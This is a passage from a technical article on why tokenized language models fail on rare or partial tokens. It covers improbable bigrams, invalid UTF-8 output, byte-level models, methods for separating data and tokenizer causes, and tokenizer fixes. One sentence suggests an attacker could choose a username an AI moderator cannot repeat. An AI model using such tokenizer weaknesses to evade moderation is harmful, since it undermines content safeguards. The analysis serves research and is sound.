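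A partial token can also be a merge residue. To build 能, BPE may first join E8 and 83 and then add BD. The token for E8 83 stays in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer uses it only for other characters that begin with the same bytes and have no token of their own. Land and Bartolo think this process explains many under-trained partial tokens. They left partial tokens out of their prompting tests because they could not build suitable prompts automatically, so their usual estimate of 0.1% to 1% excludes them.

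### Improbable bigrams

Partial tokens can cause failures even when they appear often in the training data. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, found between 1,222 and 2,956 partial tokens in each of five vocabularies, roughly 1% of the entries. Such a token can appear next to only a limited set of other tokens, and the characters it helps to spell may have unrelated meanings. The researchers therefore suspected that models learn to interpret partial tokens only in combination with the tokens that usually appear beside them.

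To test this, they built "improbable bigrams", pairs of partial tokens that complete each other but are unlikely to have occurred together in training. For example, the token E0 A4 lacks the last byte of a character, and the token 9F E8 83 BD starts with that byte. Together they encode the Devanagari letter ट followed by the Chinese character 能. A pair qualified only if its text mixed two scripts and the tokenizer encoded that text as exactly those two tokens.

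Jang and colleagues wanted to exclude failures caused by under-training, so they ranked all tokens with Land and Bartolo's indicators and discarded the lower half. For every pair, they also made a control pair from complete tokens with nearly the same ranks. They then used four prompts to test whether the models could reproduce each phrase. One asked for an exact copy, two asked about the meaning, and one asked for the output of a short Python program that printed the phrase. They counted a phrase as a failure only if the model got it wrong on all four prompts.

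In a second experiment, they gave the models the same phrases cut at character boundaries, so that ट and 能 no longer shared a token. The table shows the percentage of phrases that failed, out of 100 for most models and 71 for Mistral Nemo:

| Model | Control pairs | Improbable bigrams | Same phrases, cut at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 48 | 5 |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 20 | 77 | 50 |
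| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 33 | 12 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1 | 73 | 1 |
| Command R | 8 | 49 | 55 |

The control pairs did not have to mix scripts, so they alone could not show whether the partial tokens or the unusual text caused the failures. The second experiment is more convincing because it kept the text the same and changed how it was tokenized. Four of the five models did better with the new token sequences, even though these were longer and the tokenizer would never produce them. For Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, the partial tokens explain nearly all of the failures. Exaone still failed on half of the phrases, so the unusual text probably caused some of its errors.

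Command R did slightly worse with the new cuts. Of its 100 phrases, 81 combined Hebrew and Korean, and these accounted for the decline. But on Llama 3.1's own 38 Hebrew–Korean phrases, the new cuts reduced failures from 32 to 20, so that combination of scripts does not explain the result. Jang and colleagues suggest that Command R's much larger vocabulary may have affected how it learned its tokens, but they did not test this.

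The errors are sometimes close to the right answer. When a user asked Qwen2.5 what ট能 means, the model discussed an unreadable symbol followed by 능, the Korean reading of 能. It had apparently recognised the Chinese character but could not reproduce it. An attacker could exploit such failures by choosing a username that an AI moderator cannot repeat.

A token's training count is a poor predictor of this kind of failure. Each token appeared in the models' training data often enough to get a normal embedding, but the combination appeared rarely or never.

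### Output that is not valid text

A model whose vocabulary contains partial characters can also output them. Firestone and colleagues prove that if a vocabulary contains even one token that is not valid UTF-8 on its own, some sequences of its tokens are also invalid, the simplest being that token alone. Byte fallback does not avoid the problem, because a single byte such as E8 is not valid UTF-8. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8*, an earlier abstract of the work, states that a vocabulary covering less than all of Unicode either cannot encode some text or can produce invalid text.

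The proof shows only that invalid output is possible and doesn't establish how often it occurs. It applies no matter how well the model has learned its tokens, though a model is presumably more likely to choose a wrong byte in a character it has rarely seen.

Software can also corrupt valid output. A tokenizer may split the symbol ∀ into two tokens, one for the bytes E2 88 and one for the byte 80. Neither token is valid text on its own, so a program that converts each token to text as it arrives may display two replacement characters (�) instead of ∀. Several popular programs for running models, including vLLM and SGLang, had bugs of this kind. Their developers fixed them by making the programs wait for a complete character before displaying it.

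SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a grammar, had a similar fault. It checked whole characters, so it could not handle a token that held only part of an emoji, and it crashed on all 100 items of an emoji test. After its developers changed it to check bytes, it no longer crashed, and the model chose the right emoji in 62% of cases. Users can mistake such errors for those of a glitch token, although the model did not cause them.

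### Models that read bytes directly

A byte model needs only 256 embeddings, and ordinary text uses most of them constantly. However, *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray et al., 2025) estimates that a text contains at least four times as many bytes as tokens. A standard model spends the same amount of computation on each byte as on each token, so processing text as bytes takes more computation.

Recent byte models therefore group bytes into patches. As *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) describes the design, a small encoder reads the bytes, a large main network processes one vector per patch, and a small decoder predicts the next byte. The models differ mainly in where they place the boundaries. BLT starts a new patch where a small auxiliary model finds the next byte hard to predict. H-Net learns its boundaries during training by comparing the vectors of neighbouring bytes:

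**boundary score = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2**

The score is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are opposite. H-Net starts a new patch when the score exceeds 0.5, which tends to happen where the content changes.

Unlike a token, a patch has no row of its own in the embedding table. The model computes the patch's vector from its bytes, so even a patch that never occurred in training gets a vector built from well-trained parts. This removes the most direct cause of glitch tokens, which is an embedding that training never changed.

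### How well do byte models handle unusual text?

Researchers have mostly tested byte models on altered versions of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the best of four endings for a passage. Random guessing scores 25%. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, trained a tokenized model with the design of Llama 3.2 and a version of H-Net on the same English web text. Their H-Net gradually lengthens its patches during training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

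| Text | Tokenized model, 1.5 billion parameters | H-Net, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 49.0 | 54.9 |
| All capitals | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| Added spaces | 29.7 | 31.3 |
| Repeated characters | 26.9 | 29.9 |
| Deleted characters | 26.6 | 28.7 |
| Random capitals | 25.7 | 28.3 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the byte model is much more robust, but its average lead is smaller on altered text (3.9 points) than on unaltered text (5.9 points). It scores higher in every row, but its lead grows only when the text is in capitals. With the other four changes, both models score close to chance, so neither handles much noise.

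The original H-Net paper, *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), reports better results. When all the models had the same data and the same amount of computation, every byte model was more robust than the tokenized one. The best H-Net averaged 40.9% on the altered text. The developers had trained it only on clean text, so its advantage did not come from training on errors.

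Neither study tested the strings that tokenized models fail on, such as usernames or rare fragments. Typing errors are only a partial substitute. They can produce a merge residue, but they usually split a word into short, common tokens.

Reading bytes also does not guarantee that a model can use what it reads. CUTE is a test of spelling and character manipulation, which should favour byte models:

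| Model | Input | CUTE score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Tokens | 56.9 |
| TFree-Hat 7B | Bytes | 54.2 |
| BLT 7B | Bytes | 52.3 |
| EvaByte 6.5B | Bytes | 50.8 |
| Bolmo 7B | Bytes | 78.6 |

Three of the four byte models did worse than Olmo 3, probably because Olmo 3 had more training. Bolmo did much better, but Minixhofer and colleagues included 75 million tokens of similar exercises in its training data. When they continued training Olmo 3 on the same data, it still scored below Bolmo. Bytes therefore seem to make spelling easier to learn, but a model still needs training.

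### What byte models cost

Bolmo shows that developers do not have to train a byte model from scratch. Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3 by keeping its main network and replacing the parts that read and write tokens. They first trained the new parts to imitate the old ones on 9.8 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion, less than 1% of the text typically used to train a model. The conversion lowered the average mathematics score from 55.3 to 48.9 and raised the average programming score from 39.5 to 40.7. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the continued training rather than the change to bytes.

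Bolmo, the converted model, generates text faster than Olmo 3 only when its patches average about 6.6 bytes, compared with about 4.4 bytes for Olmo 3's tokens. Its developers can lengthen the patches further, but this lowers quality somewhat. A tokenized model can't lengthen its tokens as far, because longer tokens require a larger vocabulary and the model must score every entry at each step. In a version of OLMo 2 with one billion parameters, this scoring began to dominate the computation somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 entries.

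Long patches reduce quality partly because the main network updates its summary only at the end of each patch, a delay that *Scratchpad Patching* calls "patch lag". With patches of eight bytes, the model predicts the last byte of a patch from a summary that leaves out the seven bytes before it, which only the small encoder and decoder have processed.

Some byte models also use large tables to improve their results. BLT 7B has 10.55 billion parameters, including its table of vectors for short byte sequences. Bolmo keeps Olmo 3's token embeddings. At each byte, it looks up the longest token that ends there and adds that token's embedding to the byte's own.

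This lookup should especially help with merge residues. If the table has an entry for " includ", Bolmo uses it every time it reads the "d" in " include", whereas the tokenizer would have used only the longer token. The lookup doesn't help with a username that is missing from the training text, and the username's old embedding remains in the table. But Bolmo also receives the individual bytes, so a bad embedding is no longer its only source of information about the string.

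### What bytes cannot supply

In a pure byte model, every occurrence of a byte reaches the model as that byte, so its emission share is always 100%. However, encoding text as bytes doesn't change how often each word appears in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 misread the Cebuano word "kasarangang" as other words beginning with K. A byte model would receive all 11 letters and could probably copy them, but to learn that the word means "moderate", it would need text that uses the word.

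Rare scripts have the same problem, and UTF-8 makes it worse because it uses more bytes per character for most of them than for English. The HellaSwag tests used models trained on English text, so they provide no evidence about other scripts. On EXECUTE, a test of character skills in several languages, Bolmo scored 71.6% and Olmo 3 scored 55.1%, but the test does not measure whether a model understands what a rare word means.

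A character can be rare even when every byte that encodes it is common. The first byte of the Slavonic letter ꙮ, EA, also begins about a thousand Korean syllables, and its other two bytes occur in many common characters. A byte model trained on multilingual text would therefore have had many training examples of each byte, but almost none of the three together as ꙮ.

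## How can the two causes be told apart?

The training data is to blame for a failing token if the model would have learned the token from different text with the same tokenizer. The tokenizer is to blame if a different one would have prevented the failure with the same text. Both can be true, because how often a token appears in training depends on both the tokenizer and the text. For example, if a username has its own token but the training text hardly mentions it, the developer could prevent the failure either by adding text about that user or by using a tokenizer that doesn't make the name a token.

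Leaving a rare token out of the vocabulary works whatever made it rare, so an experiment that changes only the tokenizer tends to suggest that the tokenizer is at fault, even when the real cause is the training data. Adding training text that contains the string is a more selective test, because it helps with the username but hardly helps with a merge residue such as " includ".

Few researchers can afford to train a large model twice, so much of the evidence comes from existing models that share a tokenizer. These models usually differ in more than their training data.

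### Same tokenizer, different data

The survey by Land and Bartolo includes two groups of models that share a tokenizer but not their training text:

| Tokenizer | Model | Match between tokenizer's and model's text | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Probably the closest of the three | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | More distant | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | More distant | 200 | 999 |
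| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Same dataset | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | Same dataset | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | Different dataset | 178 | 993 |

GPT-NeoX 20B and Pythia provide a baseline because they were trained on the same dataset. GPT-NeoX 20B is three times the size of Pythia, but their counts of confirmed tokens differ by only four. OLMo is about as large as Pythia and has more than twelve times as many confirmed tokens. The method of selecting candidates hardly affects OLMo's count, since five different measurements of its embeddings led to counts between 175 and 179.

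Weight decay is a more serious confounder. A token absent from the training data keeps its random initial embedding row in GPT-NeoX and Pythia, but in OLMo v1.7 the row shrinks almost to zero, which may make the token harder to copy. Land and Bartolo suspected that this difference affects how badly models handle rare tokens, but they knew of no recent experiment that isolated its effect. Weight decay could therefore explain part of the gap between 14 and 178.

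The GPT-2 group is weaker evidence because the counts rise with model size. There are 49 confirmed tokens in GPT-2 Medium (0.4 billion parameters), 67 in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), 103 in Phi-2 (2.7 billion) and 200 in GPT-J (6 billion). Size is probably not the main reason, since in several other families the larger model has fewer confirmed tokens, but the results from these four models don't rule it out. Land and Bartolo also selected GPT-2's candidates by direction instead of length.

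The lists of failing tokens are more informative than the totals. "FFIRMED" fails in GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo, so changing the training text did not fix it, as one would expect of a merge residue. " SolidGoldMagikarp" fails in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, which suggests that its failure depends on the training text.

But a string that is rare in every developer's training text also fails in every model. " ForCanBeConverted", a piece of a programming identifier, fails in Qwen1.5, StableLM 2 and Llama 3, whose vocabularies all derive from OpenAI's cl100k. Their developers used different training text, but the identifier may have been too rare in all of it. A failure that persists across datasets could have either cause, and telling which requires counting how often the string appears in each dataset.

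### Same data, different tokenizer

*MUTANT* (November 2025) kept the text the same and changed only the last 20,000 of about 200,000 vocabulary entries. These were either ordinary BPE merges or tokens that span several words, such as "in the morning". The models used the Llama 3.2 1B architecture.

The researchers listed the entries whose embeddings were closest to the average embedding of unused dummy tokens. They varied the length of the list from 10 to 400 entries and counted how many came from the 20,000 places where the two vocabularies differed. The count was much higher for ordinary BPE than for the multi-word vocabulary, so they concluded that the multi-word vocabulary produces far fewer glitch tokens.

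The experiment shows that the multi-word tokens were better trained than the late BPE merges, but not that the whole vocabulary had fewer under-trained tokens. A list of the 400 closest entries always contains 400 entries, however well the model has learned them, so if fewer come from the last 20,000 places, more must come from the first 180,000. Multi-word tokens could even reduce the training of some shared entries, because " morning" appears one time fewer whenever the tokenizer emits "in the morning" as a single token.

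The tokenizer and the models were also trained on different mixes of text. English made up 38% of the tokenizer's text and Indian languages most of the rest, but Indian languages made up only about 20% of the models' text. A late merge for an uncommon Telugu word could therefore have had many examples in the tokenizer's text but few in the models'. Replacing that merge with one for a common English phrase would help, but so might a larger share of Telugu in the models' training text.

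*From Where Words Come* provides a stronger controlled comparison, using program code. It trained models with 100 million parameters on the same collection, each for 15.7 billion tokens, and changed only the tokenizer. One tokenizer used ordinary BPE, while the others also took into account how many projects or programming languages contained a pair before merging it. Of the 646 most suspicious tokens in each model, 640 failed Land and Bartolo's prompts with ordinary BPE, compared with 44 with the most successful alternative.

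640 is probably too low, because nearly every candidate failed the test, so the testing must have stopped too early. The researchers could also remove the 2,000 most suspicious tokens from the BPE vocabulary without making the encoded text longer, so the tokenizer hardly used many more than 640 of its entries.

This result doesn't settle the matter in favour of the tokenizer explanation, because many of the tokens that disappeared had a low string count. They were names from one or a few projects and rarely appeared in the training text. The tokens that remained were mostly pieces of common words, such as "OOLEAN", "scriptors" and "trieve", which have a low emission share. The experiment shows which change would have prevented the failures, not where each token's occurrences went. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger model might have learned some of the 640 from the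 same number of examples.

Such experiments have their own confounder, the amount of text each model is trained on. Developers usually train each model for a fixed number of tokens, and a tokenizer with longer tokens fits more text into that number. In *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of models that differ only in their tokenizers, the model with GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on 264 GB of text and the one with Qwen 3's on 411 GB. *TokSuite* also includes a version in which the models were trained on the same text, and their relative robustness stayed much the same.

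The difference was trivial in the code experiment, where the two tokenizers averaged 3.62 and 3.64 bytes per token. It was larger in *MUTANT*, where the multi-word tokenizer needed 1.12 tokens per English word, compared with 1.33 for ordinary BPE, so the same number of tokens covered about a fifth more English text. Even that difference is small if the under-trained tokens are thousands of times too rare.

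Tokenizers are themselves built from text, which also makes it harder to separate tokenizer causes from data causes. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared 25 pairs of tokenizers in otherwise identical models, with each pair differing in one choice. The largest change came from building the tokenizer on English text alone instead of a balanced mixture, which made the models worse at predicting text in 31 languages. Some of the English-only tokenizers also wrongly deleted bytes missing from their vocabularies, and the study measured prediction in general, not failures on rare tokens. Still, the result suggests that unsuitable tokenizer text can cause much of the damage, even if the algorithm and the model's training text are fine.

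Even within one language, the way a developer extends a vocabulary can affect how many of the new tokens are rare. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes two methods of adding 8,000 Estonian tokens to Llama 3's tokenizer. One took them from a newly trained Estonian tokenizer, and the other continued Llama 3's own BPE merges on Estonian text. In the same 10,000 Estonian documents, the first method left more of the new tokens with low counts, probably because tokens from a separate tokenizer fit less well with the existing merge rules.

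Researchers can also estimate the effect of a vocabulary entry without training a second model. BPE adds tokens in order until the vocabulary is full, so the last strings it adds should be similar to the ones it would have added next. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) uses this to compare the probabilities a model gives to strings just inside and just outside the vocabulary. In models with 850 million parameters, a string was about 2.7 times as probable if it had its own token. Late entries are therefore not usually under-trained. But the figure is an average, so a few badly trained tokens would hardly change it.

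### Same tokenizer, different model size

If both causes lay entirely in the counts, two models with the same tokenizer and the same text should fail on the same tokens. Land and Bartolo's survey has five pairs from the same family:

| Family | Confirmed in the smaller model | Confirmed in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Medium: 49 | XL: 67 |
| Llama 2 | 7B: 20 | 70B: 32 |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 556 | 70B: 462 |
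| Command R | 35B: 306 | 104B: 75 |
| Gemma | 2B: 3,161 | 7B: 800 |

The larger model has fewer failures in three families and more in two. Gemma shows the biggest absolute drop, but its larger model was also trained on more data. According to *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on the models, the smaller was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the larger on 6 trillion. If the data mixture was the same, a token that appeared 100 times in the smaller model's training data appeared about 200 times in the larger model's. Comparing the two models therefore can't separate the benefit of more parameters from the benefit of more training on each token.

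The true gap may also be wider than the table shows. Land and Bartolo tested 5,117 tokens in each Gemma model, and 62% of them failed in the smaller one. For OLMo, where 18% of the candidates failed, testing the rest of the vocabulary added few cases, but the smaller Gemma model probably has many more failing tokens beyond the cut-off.

The same report helps explain why both Gemma models have so many failures. Google took their tokenizer from Gemini, its multilingual model family, for compatibility, but trained Gemma mainly on English text. The training data therefore contained much less text in other languages than the vocabulary was designed for. This points to training data as a cause of the high totals, but it does not explain the difference between the two model sizes.

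In a later pair of models, the difference in failures also depends heavily on the test. Tang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B fails on 17.17% of its vocabulary and the 70B version on 12.38%, a difference of 6,148 tokens. About half of these are tokens whose characters a model miscounts but which it can repeat and spell. Another 23% are tokens that it can repeat but not spell, and 27% are tokens that it cannot repeat. On repetition alone, the larger model has 14% fewer failures, close to the 17% drop between the two Llama 3 models in Land and Bartolo's much stricter test. So the larger Llama models are somewhat better at repeating tokens, but in Llama 3.1 the biggest improvement is in counting characters. Tang and colleagues do not report how long Meta trained either model.

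These pairs show that the number of examples needed varies from model to model, so a researcher who compares datasets or tokenizers should keep model size and training length fixed. The pairs can't identify the cause of a shortage, because the tokenizer and the mixture of text are roughly the same within each pair.

### Same model, different tokens

Retokenization gives the same model the same characters, split into different tokens from the same vocabulary, so only the token numbers change. Tang and colleagues tried this with the glitch token "fortawesome", for which the model had described a game about building forts. When they replaced the glitch token with a sequence of other tokens, the model described the icon library.

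The successful retokenization shows that the model knew about the library and could connect it with those characters, so the fault lay in the single token. It does not show why that token had so little training, because two different causes would produce the same result. The unspaced spelling may have been rare in the training text, while the model learned about the library from other spellings. Or the unspaced spelling may have been common, but the tokenizer may usually have split it differently because of the punctuation around it.

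How much a success proves depends on the task. Models can copy random letters almost perfectly, so a model can copy a retokenized username without knowing anything about the user. Correctly answering a question about a string's meaning is better evidence of knowledge. GPT-4o's use of Chinese phrases is an intermediate case. It wrote sentences containing the phrases much more often when the researchers split the phrases into separate words, so it could evidently use the words, but either cause may explain why the long tokens lacked training.

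A failed retokenization is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the tokenizer would never produce the new sequence. The model may have learned the text but still fail to recognise it in that form. Another split may work better, but a researcher who tries many is likely to find one that passes by luck. Tang and colleagues guard against this by confirming the chosen split on separate prompts. For 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, no sequence of sound tokens spelled the same text, so there was no alternative to try.

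### Diagnosing a single token

A developer who has the tokenizer, both sets of text and the model's weights can examine a suspicious token directly:

1. **Encode it again.** Turn the token into text and encode that text. If something else comes back, the entry is unreachable and the fault lies in the tokenizer or its configuration. Repeat the test inside ordinary sentences, since a space or a punctuation mark can change the result. *TokEval*, the test suite by Meister, can check a whole vocabulary for unreachable entries.
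2. **Count the string in both texts.** Search for the characters in the tokenizer's sample and in the model's training text, and divide by the size of each. Use the text in its final form, after cleaning and deduplication.
3. **Compute the emission share.** Encode the model's training text, count how often the token itself comes out, and divide by the string count.
4. **Read the embedding.** Compare it with the rows of common and unused tokens. This cannot separate the causes, because both can leave the same short row. It is a check on the counts. If a token has a count of zero but a well-trained row, somebody has probably counted the wrong text or used a different version of the tokenizer.
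5. **Retokenize the string.** Ask the model about its meaning, first with the original token and then with other tokens.

The counts can be combined into one measure of how much training the token has lost. The expected string count is the string's frequency in the tokenizer's sample multiplied by the size of the model's training text. Then:

**shortfall = (expected string count / actual string count) × (1 / emission share)**

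The loss due to the data is the ratio of string counts, and the loss due to the tokenizer is 1 divided by the emission share.

In an invented example, the tokenizer is built from a 10-gigabyte sample and the model is trained on 10 terabytes of text. One token, " Velorubix", is a username from a forum that the developer later filtered out, and another, " umbrel", is a fragment of " umbrella".

| | " Velorubix" | " umbrel" |
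|---|---|---|
| Same token after encoding again | Yes | Yes |
| String count in the tokenizer's sample | 6,000 | 40,000 |
| Expected string count in the training text | 6,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Actual string count | 240 | 38,000,000 |
| Training count | 216 | 190 |
| Emission share | 90% | 0.0005% |
| Loss due to the data | 25,000-fold | 1.05-fold |
| Loss due to the tokenizer | 1.11-fold | 200,000-fold |
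| Length of input row, compared with the median | 3% | 3% |
| Result of retokenization | Copies the name but knows nothing about the user | Recognises the start of "umbrella" |

The two tokens appeared about equally often in training, and their embeddings look equally poor. Only comparing how often each string occurs with how often the tokenizer emits its token distinguishes them. If the developer put the forum back into the training data, the username would occur about 6 million times and the tokenizer would emit its token about 5.4 million times. The fragment has no missing text to restore, and even another 38 million occurrences of its characters would add only about 190 to its training count.

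Other tokens will fall between these extremes. If a string is 100 times rarer than expected and its emission share is 1%, the data and the tokenizer contribute equally to a 10,000-fold shortfall, so blaming only one of them would be arbitrary.

The formula should be used only on tokens already known to have a low training count. A well-trained token such as "re" also has a large shortfall because the string occurs mostly inside longer tokens, but the token can still appear millions of times by itself. The formula breaks down if the training text never contains the string, because the loss due to the data is then infinite and the emission share has to be measured on another text.

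Outsiders can do only part of this procedure. If a tokenizer is public, they can estimate emission shares from any text similar to the training text, because the share depends mainly on the tokenizer and on the words that contain the string. That lets them make a good case that "CHANTABILITY" is a residue in DeepSeek-V3. They cannot make a good case that the training text hardly contained "referentziak", because only DeepSeek can count how often it appears there.

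If a model fails on a token that occurs often in training and has a normal embedding, the failure must have a cause other than these two, such as a lack of text that reveals the token's spelling or an unusual combination with neighbouring tokens.

### A failure that fits neither explanation

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 continued the user's text when it was sent the message "see the below —". *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that the model supplied a proof when the message was "see the math proof below". When asked why it had written this, the model consistently said the user had written it. One reader saw the behaviour in about 70% of attempts. Another failed to reproduce it more than 30 times on Claude's website but succeeded through Anthropic's API.

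Tang and colleagues cite the post as a glitch-token case, but nobody has identified a vocabulary entry that the model fails to read, and the words and the dash are extremely common.

Tests of similar triggers point to a different cause. Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”*, a blog post, reports more than 1,300 requests to the model. Messages of only three hyphens led to replies averaging 1,326 tokens, often complete stories or technical documents. Two hyphens led to replies averaging 96 tokens, typically a remark that the message looked empty. Three hyphens draw a horizontal line in Markdown, a common notation for formatting documents, but two do not. The HTML tag for a horizontal line had no effect, so representing a line was not enough to trigger the long replies.

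When a message opened with three hyphens and ended with "layout: post", some replies began with "_id" or "_title", extending "post" to "post_id" or "post_title". The model had processed the user's characters correctly and continued the text. A model that misread a glitch token would be unlikely to do that.

The most informative test varied the system prompt but kept the user's message, three hyphens, the same, so its tokens and their embeddings did not change. With no system prompt, the model produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. With "You are a helpful assistant", it still produced one in 9 of 12. With a system prompt saying that it was chatting with a user, it produced none in 24. The model apparently failed to identify where the user's message ended and its own reply should begin, and a description of the conversation corrected this.

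The samples are small, and the blog did not test "see the below —" itself, so a shared cause is an inference. But the two behaviours are very similar, and neither resembles a failure to read a rare token. Adding training text that contains these words or removing entries from the vocabulary would probably not help.

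## What can a developer change before training a model?

Before training, a developer can change the vocabulary, the training text and how the tokenizer splits that text. The right change depends on whether a token is rare because its string seldom occurs in the text or because the tokenizer usually encodes that string with other tokens. Fixing one of these problems does little for a token that has the other. Changing the vocabulary doesn't affect how often a string occurs in the training text, but it helps by giving vocabulary entries to other strings that occur more often.

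### Matching the tokenizer's text to the model's

A developer can avoid vocabulary entries whose strings are rare in the training text by training the tokenizer on a random sample of the model's final text. The sample needs to come after filtering and deduplication because either step can remove nearly every copy of a string. Land and Bartolo recommend a representative sample, and their survey offers the best evidence for it. OLMo, which uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on different text, had far more under-trained tokens than the two models trained on the same dataset as the tokenizer, though weight decay may explain part of the difference.

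Training a tokenizer takes little compute, but a developer who wants to test small models while still choosing documents needs one before the final text exists. The developer can use a provisional tokenizer, but will have to encode all the text again later with the final one.

A proportional sample also has a drawback for small languages. If Cebuano makes up 0.01% of the text, few of its words will get their own vocabulary entries, and Cebuano users will need more tokens for the same sentence. Giving Cebuano a larger share of the tokenizer's sample shortens its encodings but creates entries that rarely appear in the model's training data. The only way to avoid this trade-off is to add more Cebuano to both the tokenizer's sample and the training data.

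Developers who want to reuse an existing tokenizer can test whether it suits the new text. In a position paper, Alqahtani and colleagues propose a formal decision step in which developers measure how well the old vocabulary covers the new text, then keep, adapt or replace it. They do not test whether this procedure reduces failures. For rare tokens, the most useful measurement is a list of the vocabulary entries that hardly appear when the old tokenizer encodes the new text.

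Even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on similar text, processing that text differently can create a mismatch. Land and Bartolo therefore advise preprocessing the tokenizer's training text, the model's training text and users' input identically. For example, either converting all line endings to line feeds or leaving them unchanged in all three places would prevent unused carriage-return tokens like those in Mistral's vocabulary.

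They also advise care with control markers that appear as ordinary text. They found that many models had been trained on markers they expected to be unused, probably because programming guides spell out these markers and the tokenizer converts them into the real control tokens. Consistent preprocessing takes little effort, but the developer has to maintain it for as long as people use the model.

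### Limiting the influence of one document

Even a representative sample may include a file that repeats one name thousands of times. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count. If document d contains the pair c_d times and the limit is k, the tokenizer's training program would use

**capped count = Σ_d min(c_d, k)**

With a limit of 10 per document, the file that repeats "Qzvmarker" 20,000 times adds only 10 to the count of each pair in it. This is far below the 5,000 a pair needed in that example, so the string never becomes a token. A word that occurs once in each of 6,000 documents keeps its full count.

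Land and Bartolo did not test the idea. The closest test is the code experiment in *From Where Words Come*, where accounting for how many projects or programming languages contained a pair greatly reduced the number of failing tokens.

A cap requires the training program to record which document each word came from. Capping each word's count per document before training is simpler, but it misses a fragment that one document repeats inside many different names. A low cap also undercounts ordinary words in long documents, which could make the encoded text longer.

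### Checks before the main run

Checking a tokenizer before training finds problems while the vocabulary is still easy to change, although the checks themselves don't change the string count or the emission share. The simplest check is to re-encode every vocabulary entry to find unreachable tokens. Meister's suite of sixteen automatic checks includes this one, as well as tests for missing bytes and for text that changes when the tokenizer encodes and decodes it. Such tests often take seconds, whereas training a model to compare tokenizers can take days or weeks.

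The suite also reports the fraction of vocabulary entries that occur at least once in a chosen text. This measure can miss under-trained tokens, because it includes entries that occur only once. A developer has to encode the whole training text anyway, and can count exactly how often each entry occurs at the same time.

Land and Bartolo also recommend inspecting the embeddings after a small trial run, which can reveal mistakes that the counts miss, such as a difference between two versions of the tokenizer software. Row length is a weak signal in a short run because unused rows shrink slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00015 and weight decay of 0.1, an unused input row still has 97% of its starting length after 2,000 steps.

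However, the developer knows each embedding's starting values. In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, weight decay can shrink an unused token's input row but cannot change its direction. Any input row whose direction has changed therefore belongs to a token that appeared in the training data.

A trial can also raise false alarms. A token that appears once per 10 billion tokens will probably be missing from a trial of one billion, but would appear about 1,000 times in a main run of 10 trillion.

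### Keeping merge residues out of the vocabulary

BPE needs "includ" to build "include", but the model does not need an embedding for "includ". Three modified versions of BPE therefore remove such residues, which have a low emission share, from the model's vocabulary and add other tokens in their place.

**Picky BPE.** After each merge, the algorithm of Chizhov and colleagues calculates how much of each component the new token has absorbed:

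**absorbed share = count of the pair / count of the component before the merge**

The algorithm removes a token when a merge absorbs at least a chosen share of its remaining occurrences. In the toy example from earlier, "includ" occurs 200 times, and BPE merges 140 of those occurrences with "e". The absorbed share is 0.7, so "includ" stays if the threshold is 0.9. When BPE later merges the remaining 60 with "ing", the share is 1, and the algorithm removes "includ". A removed token can return if it becomes the best merge candidate again. To encode new text, the tokenizer replays the merges and removals in their original order.

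Chizhov and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 on a joint English–German vocabulary of 8,192 entries. The strictest setting removed 805 tokens and shortened the encoded English text by 1.1% and the German by 0.8%. The tokens that replaced them included whole words such as " renovated" and " overcoat".

Translation quality hardly changed. English–German models with 8,192 entries scored between 30.0 and 30.6 on BLEU, compared with 30.1 for ordinary BPE. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers lacked the computing power to compare large language models. Their abstract says the method eliminates under-trained tokens, but their frequency counts show that some rare tokens remain, because a threshold on a share does not guarantee any particular count.

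*Scaffold-BPE* (Lian, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares counts instead of shares. After each merge, the algorithm checks how often each component still occurs by itself. A component that occurs by itself less often than the next pair in line for merging becomes a "scaffold" token, which the tokenizer can use internally but never passes to the model. To encode "Arizona", the tokenizer builds the scaffold token "zona" and merges it into the whole word. If "zona" is left over at the end, the tokenizer splits it into "zon" and "a".

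Chizhov and colleagues object that this final split does not follow the order of events in training, and they say this makes encodings inaccurate and longer. But Lian and colleagues measured slightly shorter encodings than with ordinary BPE, at 3.889 bytes per token instead of 3.879.

Scaffold-BPE has the most extensive tests on language models. Lian and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, using vocabularies of 32,000 entries. The table shows the average score on seven tests of common-sense reasoning:

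| Parameters | Ordinary BPE | Scaffold-BPE |
|---|---|---|
| 468 million | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| 1.2 billion | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 58.8 | 60.0 |

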